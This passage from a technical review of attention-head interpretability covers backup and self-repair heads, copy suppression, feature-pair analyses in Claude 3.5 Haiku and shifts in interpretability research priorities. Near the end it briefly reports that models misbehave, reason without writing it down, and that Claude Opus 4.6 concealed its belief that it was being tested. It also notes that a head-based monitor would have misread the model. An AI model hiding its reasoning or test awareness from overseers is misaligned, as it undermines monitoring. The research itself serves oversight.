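"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the response. They call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight. According to the fitted line, one counterweight in Gemma 2 9B contributes about −1.06 to the verdict on true statements at dose 1 and −0.33 at dose 0. Someone who compared only these two points would see an apparent repair of 0.73, although the component was opposing a weaker signal.

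The study covered 81 later components, mostly neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 acting in the same direction. Lines fitted to the results at three doses explained 65 to 91% of the variance at intermediate doses in each model.

#### What remains of the earlier findings

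Ahmad and colleagues tested whole heads only in GPT-2 small, where they altered two of the three Name Movers. Seven of the ten later circuit heads they tested responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. The strongest by far was the Negative Name Mover 10.7, with a slope of −0.89. Five of the seven were Backup Name Movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

The compensation is still real, and ablation still understates what a head does. The results are evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but a straight line does not rule out backup, because a head that supplies more of the name as the Name Movers supply less would also produce one. The researchers also report that curves fitted the intermediate doses better than lines, and that they have not ruled out components that are inactive until an ablation.

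Uncontrolled doses may explain some of the variation between prompts that Rushing and Nanda found. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of head 9.6 gave a dose below −1 or above 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

The two studies also disagree about normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This may be because the studies used different interventions. Replacing a neuron's value with its partner's does not necessarily shrink the final vector, whereas deleting a head usually does.

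### Finding backups with a second ablation

A perfectly inactive backup can look the same as an irrelevant head until its primary head fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. A candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

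where $z_0$ is the intact model's logits, $z_S$ the logits without the primary set $S$, and $u$ the candidate. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on likely tokens. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took six minutes on one graphics processor.

The indirect-object circuit shows why a second round is useful. The table gives the drop in logit difference from its starting value of 2.57 on Gong and colleagues' prompts.

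| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Sum of losses one at a time | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group seems to matter much while the other is present. With the three Name Movers as the primary set, the score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard attribution method tested on the intact model did so 67% of the time. Ranking heads by their attention to the right name in the intact model did as well as the score, at 96%, but a researcher can only use that measure after learning what the backups do. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups, but freezing all eight at their normal outputs after removing the Name Movers caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, so the other four may also take part in the repair.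 Holding the normalisation fixed raised the 94% to 98%, so rescaling does not explain the result.

Gong and colleagues also weakened the Name Movers in four equal steps. The size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, which fits the dose account. The eight backups already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 without the Name Movers, so as a group they were not dormant, although Gong and colleagues describe them that way.

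The evidence from larger models is weaker. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads and then the ten highest-scoring remaining heads. Removing those ten always did more damage than removing ten random heads instead. However, in three of the eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the ten by ordinary single ablation did even more damage. The test shows that the heads matter for induction, but not that they are backups.

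Searching again after removing a circuit doesn't always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that represent whether something is animate. After removing the circuit found in each of four models, the researchers searched again and recovered almost none of the performance. They conclude that no strong, compact backup exists, but they don't rule out one that is spread over many connections or that requires a different search method to find.

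### Backups and heads that work at the same time

A task can also survive the loss of a head because many heads contribute to it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models that process images and text on images that conflict with what the models had learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many of the model's answers. In 85.5% of the cases where the answer changed, removing any one head alone was not enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head, L15 H7, accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

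The researchers use "compensated" for cases where removing any single head did not change the answer, but these cases can occur without compensation. Suppose an answer leads by 3 logits and 21 heads each add 0.2 to that lead. If no other component responds, removing one head leaves a lead of 2.8, and removing all 21 reverses the answer. In the study, removing single heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, as expected if the heads' contributions add up.

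Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of redundancy by removing heads one at a time and then together, and comparing the losses in logits. If the heads only work at the same time, the joint loss should be close to the sum of the separate losses. If they back each other up, the joint loss should be larger than that sum, as with the 11 heads in GPT-2 small. Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because it changes only when the correct answer loses its lead.

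Ablating a large group of heads can make a job seem to be shared by more heads than it is. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links induction in Pythia-2.8b to a community of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Removing all 443 eliminated 97.1% of the behaviour, while removing the same number of other heads eliminated 2.9%. But removing another control set, which shared 222 heads with the community, eliminated 90.5%. Induction can therefore break without the whole community being removed, so the 97.1% result does not show that all 443 heads perform it.

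### Compensation at different model sizes

GPT-2 small already has backup heads, so finding them in a large model does not show that redundancy grows with size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured compensation in six Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Removing the same number of heads would do different amounts of damage in different models, so they removed the heads that retrieve the right name until each model had lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured how much of this loss the rest of the model restored.

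Two suppression heads in each model were separated from the other heads. Like GPT-2 small's Negative Name Movers, these heads lower the logit of a name they attend to, and they can compensate for a removed head by lowering it less. The table gives average changes in logits on 2,000 prompts. Its last column is the share of the removed contribution that the model restored.

| Model | Contribution removed | Restored by suppression heads | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLP blocks and rescaling | Final loss | Share restored |
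|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12b | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models restored more than they had lost, while the two largest restored about a third of their loss. The change is closer to a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. Gupta and colleagues propose that smaller models overshoot in the middle layers and rely on suppression heads to correct this, so they have more suppression to release after a head is removed. That explanation fits Pythia-410m, but in the 1b and 1.4b models, heads other than the suppression heads produced nearly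 all the recovery.

The larger models still have backup heads. Nine heads supplied 90% of the positive response in Pythia-410m, compared with one in Pythia-1b and 34 in Pythia-12b. Larger models also have more heads, and the share that responded was similar in Pythia-410m (2.3%) and Pythia-6.9b (3.1%). Freezing the responding heads in Pythia-12b raised the final loss by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' changes cancel others', but did not test this.

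Blocking one kind of compensation can also leave another in place. In Pythia-1b, freezing the one main responder raised the final loss by only 0.10 logits. Freezing the suppression heads as well brought the loss to 0.82 logits, about the full amount removed.

The trend also appeared when the researchers reduced the heads' weights to 4-bit precision instead of removing the heads. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410m to 91% in Pythia-12b. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

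These results count against the idea that larger models are always better at replacing a lost head, but they come from one task with templated prompts and a single training run at each size. They do not contradict the 70% restored in Chinchilla 7B, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested factual recall. Less compensation does not necessarily make single heads more important, because a larger model can divide a job among more heads. Rivière and Trott suggested that heads in Pythia-410m share jobs in this way, but that model also compensated fully in Gupta and colleagues' test, so backup could partly explain why its single heads mattered so little.

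## What a head does over all text, and units other than the head

Most of the jobs described so far were identified using prompts written for a single task. If ablating a head ruins multiple-choice answers, the head contributes to them, but it may also do several unrelated things, or its role in answering may be one case of a more general job. Researchers have to study the head over ordinary text to find out which. One team did this for a head in GPT-2 small, and Anthropic did it for several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size the company has not disclosed.

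### A Negative Name Mover on web text

In the indirect-object circuit, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (also written L10 H7) attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer. It is odd for training to produce a head that works against the model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained it by examining the head on an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. There it has one main job:

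1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

Copy suppression usually improves the model's predictions. The indirect-object prompts are an exception because the copied word is correct in them. The label "Negative Name Mover" therefore described a side effect of a more general job. Copy suppression might also explain the similar head in GPT-2 medium that lowers "John" instead, if earlier layers of that model still favour "John" at that point.

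Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, it lowers that token's logit more than almost any other, placing it among the ten lowered most. McDougall and colleagues also built a query from the prediction of a token and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. The same token's key was the best match 95.7% of the time.

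They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They scored the result as

$$1 - \frac{D_{kept}}{D_{removed}}$$

where $D_{removed}$ is how far the model's predictions move, on average, when the head's direct effect is mean-ablated, and $D_{kept}$ is how far they move when only copy suppression remains. The score was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head attends gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of what the description misses is in the output. It also does not predict when the head will act or how strongly.

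The two negative heads, which suppress less when the Name Movers are gone, account for 39% of the self-repair on the indirect-object task.

### Pairs of features behind an attention score

A head in a larger model may respond to something less visible than a repeated word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to find out what, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to find features, directions that often have a readable meaning. The query-key match before softmax, called the attention score, then splits into one term for each pair of features:

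$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j + \text{remainder}$$

Here $f_i$ and $a_i$ are the features and their strengths at the query position, $g_j$ and $b_j$ are the features and their strengths at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder comes from bias terms and the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is the one they found for the heads that attend back to "Sue".

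| Feature at the final "Mary" | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

The first match is ordinary induction, and the second depends on meaning. Together they give a score of 5. The head must compare positions along at least two directions to produce this pattern, because with only one, the rows of the table would be multiples of each other. Kamath and colleagues found further matches and call their own account a dramatic oversimplification.

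In a simpler version of the prompt, with "Aunt Sally", removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of selected heads made the model stop answering "Sally" and give generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. With the attention of the remaining heads frozen, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

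Kamath and colleagues also used the method to find heads that compare two things. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and check it against the question, but they found no clear sign of that. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so their job seems to extend beyond colours, though the researchers don't know how far.

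An attention score only partly explains where a head attends, because softmax makes positions compete. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to a name if there is one, otherwise to the last comma" by scoring names higher than commas, and looking at one pair of positions at a time would not reveal the rule. Kamath and colleagues also warn that their labels describe what a head does on the given prompt, and they generally expect it to do other things on other prompts.

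### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) followed up on that warning with a tool of the same name, which shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and breaks chosen attention scores into pairs of features. They used it on four heads, and the results were less tidy with each one.

#### Fuzzy induction

The first head continues patterns that match only loosely. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head copies a word, so only its QK circuit is unusual.

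Other heads in the model match words across languages, match opposites, or match the first items of two lists. The standard induction score misses these matches because it counts only identical tokens. A survey that used this score would find the literal induction heads, which are often in early layers, but underrate the fuzzy ones in the middle layers.

#### A head with three unrelated jobs

Earlier work at Anthropic had found that an early-layer head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw the head also attend between the parts of years and long words that the tokenizer had split. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

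Luger and colleagues checked whether these are different jobs for the head or only look different to a reader. They projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the directions in which they vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each projection. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They have not done a stricter test, which would be to build three smaller heads, each with one behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original.

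Even a clearly separate job can have unexpected details. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had indicated that limit.

#### Answer selection

In the 2025 study, some heads answered multiple-choice questions by matching a "correct answer" feature at the right option. The texts on which one of these heads was most active included no multiple-choice questions. This head also attends to relevant content when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, its OV circuit copies what is stored at the attended position.

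The features involved are different each time. The multiple-choice query feature, for example, is never active together with the sentiment key feature. Two findings suggest that the head still does one job, rather than several that follow the same template. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, without clusters. Features for different kinds of relevant content, which are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, also ended up close together after passing through the head's key weights. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

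Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one job, roughly to pick out the content the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The guess fits the decision heads in open models, which also seem to copy a selected option regardless of why the model selected it.

A description such as "attends to the correct answer" can fail even on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still stronger at the correct option in about 93% of cases, but the answer-selection heads often attended to the wrong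 option.

A second match in the same heads caused the drop in accuracy. A feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative appeared in the query and combined negatively with harm-related features in the keys. Suppressing this feature, even only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, restored accuracy to 93%. A monitor that treated the option these heads attend to as the model's own judgment would have been wrong here. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, kept 100% accuracy under the same pressure, so a head can also receive new signals after further training.

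#### The item that does not belong

The fourth head is most active on places, people and teams. It attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. It also attends from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

Luger and colleagues therefore wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was highest on the foreign city. The head's weights explain why. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the query and key matrices are applied and the averages subtracted, the cosine is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign ones.

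The rule is much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the odd item is Ivory Coast, and the head attends from "Ivory" to the "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. But some of the head's strongest examples have no odd item, and others are not about places. The 98% is therefore strong evidence that the head uses this mechanism, but not evidence that the mechanism accounts for most of what the head does.

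### Whether larger models have heads with more jobs

One head in GPT-2 small has a single main job, and one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku has three. This doesn't establish that heads take on more jobs in larger models, because the heads are too few and were not chosen at random. Luger and colleagues picked the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single job, like head 10.7. Small models also have heads with several uses, such as the successor head in Pythia-1.4b.

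The number of jobs a head has also depends on how broadly one describes them. McDougall and colleagues count copy suppression as one job because the same rule applies to company names, cities and drugs. "Picking out relevant content" might be one job in the same sense. But McDougall and colleagues could turn their description into an ablation and measure what it left out, and nobody has yet described the answer-selection head's job precisely enough to do that.

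Some evidence suggests that the signals heads respond to are harder to describe in larger models. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of earlier components' outputs make a head attend where it does on a given prompt. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and the researchers then tested whether the description distinguished texts with a strong signal from random ones. On the indirect-object task, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m are about the same size, so size is not the only cause of the differences. The test also depends on how well a language model can describe a signal, so a low share does not prove that the signals have no meaning.

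When they gave the models the task in several languages, the circuits shared many heads, but the signals that directed those heads were often specific to a language. Comparing only the heads would therefore overstate how similar the circuits are.

### Three reasons a head may be the wrong unit

A head can be a poor unit of explanation because it does several jobs, does only part of one, or does a single job that is too complicated to describe briefly. Each of these problems needs a different solution.

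A head with several jobs needs to be split. This may be easier than splitting an MLP neuron, which always writes along one direction. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, the output of other neurons is needed to distinguish them. A head can write along many directions (64 in GPT-2 small), so it can keep its jobs separate by using different directions for each. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without any superposition. They have not determined whether the line-width head is.

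If a job were spread over several heads, researchers would have to study those heads together to identify it. Lieberum and colleagues suggested this kind of spreading, called attention superposition, for the single-letter heads in Chinchilla. A real case would be a behaviour that becomes clear only when one looks at a few heads together, or one hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else. Several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku work together to decide where to break a line, but they don't qualify, because each head's part can be understood on its own. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example in a real large language model.

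The closest later evidence is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weights into small parts without regard to the boundaries between heads. The parts in the attention layers were interpretable and usually spanned several heads. The paper examines three behaviours, mainly in one layer: attending to the previous token, moving information from the previous syntactic boundary, and distinguishing two uses of words like "there". This is good evidence that heads share computations, but it does not by itself meet the stricter standard, because previous-token behaviour, at least, is often easy to identify in a single head.

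If a job is too high-dimensional, neither splitting heads nor combining them would help. The answer-selection head may be an example. It seems to match many kinds of relevant content, each with its own features, and a complete account might have to list them all. Luger and colleagues suspect that a sum of very simple heads, each comparing one direction in the query with one in the key, could not imitate every real head well. They don't know whether most jobs need a few dimensions, a number researchers have interpreted before, or nearly the full width of a head.

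The number often seems manageable on a narrow set of prompts. Three dimensions captured most of what Chinchilla's correct-letter heads used, and most of the signals that Franco and colleagues traced used only one direction. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates the part of a query-key match due to one property, such as a word's category or which items belong together, and finds interpretable low-dimensional subspaces for such properties in large language models. But a head that needs only one direction on any given prompt can still need dozens over all text.

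### Replacing heads with learned units

Researchers have partly solved the equivalent problem for MLP blocks by training a transcoder, a substitute block whose units are rarely active and often easier to interpret than the original neurons. Three methods attempt something similar for attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced the last of them.

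| Method | What it learns | How it treats attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output sparse autoencoder | features in the output of a whole attention layer | starts after the model's own heads have attended |
| Multi-token transcoder | features that replace the layer's output | mixes the original heads' patterns, held fixed |
| Low-rank sparse attention | many small substitute heads | learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of features |

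In all three, each learned unit writes along a single direction. This could in principle handle both polysemantic heads and attention superposition. A head with three jobs writes in a different direction for each, so each job can become a separate unit. When five heads share a job, their outputs still add up to one direction.

The same design causes trouble for jobs with many possible outputs. A successor head needs a different output direction for each answer, so a method with one direction per unit divides it into many units, although "produce the next item" describes it better. Copying has the same problem. The learned units also do little to explain why the model attends where it does. The autoencoder is applied only after the attention pattern has been computed, and the QK circuits in the other two methods can be as high-dimensional as before.

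When Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders and attention-output autoencoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, errors accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the explanation. They instead used autoencoders on the residual stream and kept the original heads. With this approach, their account of the MLP blocks may hold only for the prompt being studied. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) identifies another challenge for these methods: attention outputs are concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

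Luger and colleagues suggest trying the replacements first on early-layer heads that people already understand. If a method failed to separate the line-width head's three jobs, we would have little reason to trust it on a head that nobody can describe.

#### The case for a model's own neurons

Some researchers now doubt that MLP blocks need replacement units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also conclude that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

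Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

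This makes it less likely that large models are impossible to interpret in general. It does not apply directly to heads, because a head can write in many directions and its output depends on two positions at once. In factual recall, what the MLP blocks do may be easier to interpret than what the heads do.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely into interpretable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move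 away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

These decisions are evidence that full mechanistic accounts have not scaled as quickly as two of the best-resourced teams had hoped. They are weaker evidence that such accounts can't scale, because the reasons Lindsey gives are partly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating now. A team could reasonably change course for these reasons even if the older programme were going well. The announcement also doesn't measure how many heads have identifiable jobs.

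Text-based tools can describe what a vector seems to represent, but they don't identify the heads that helped produce it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a residual-stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
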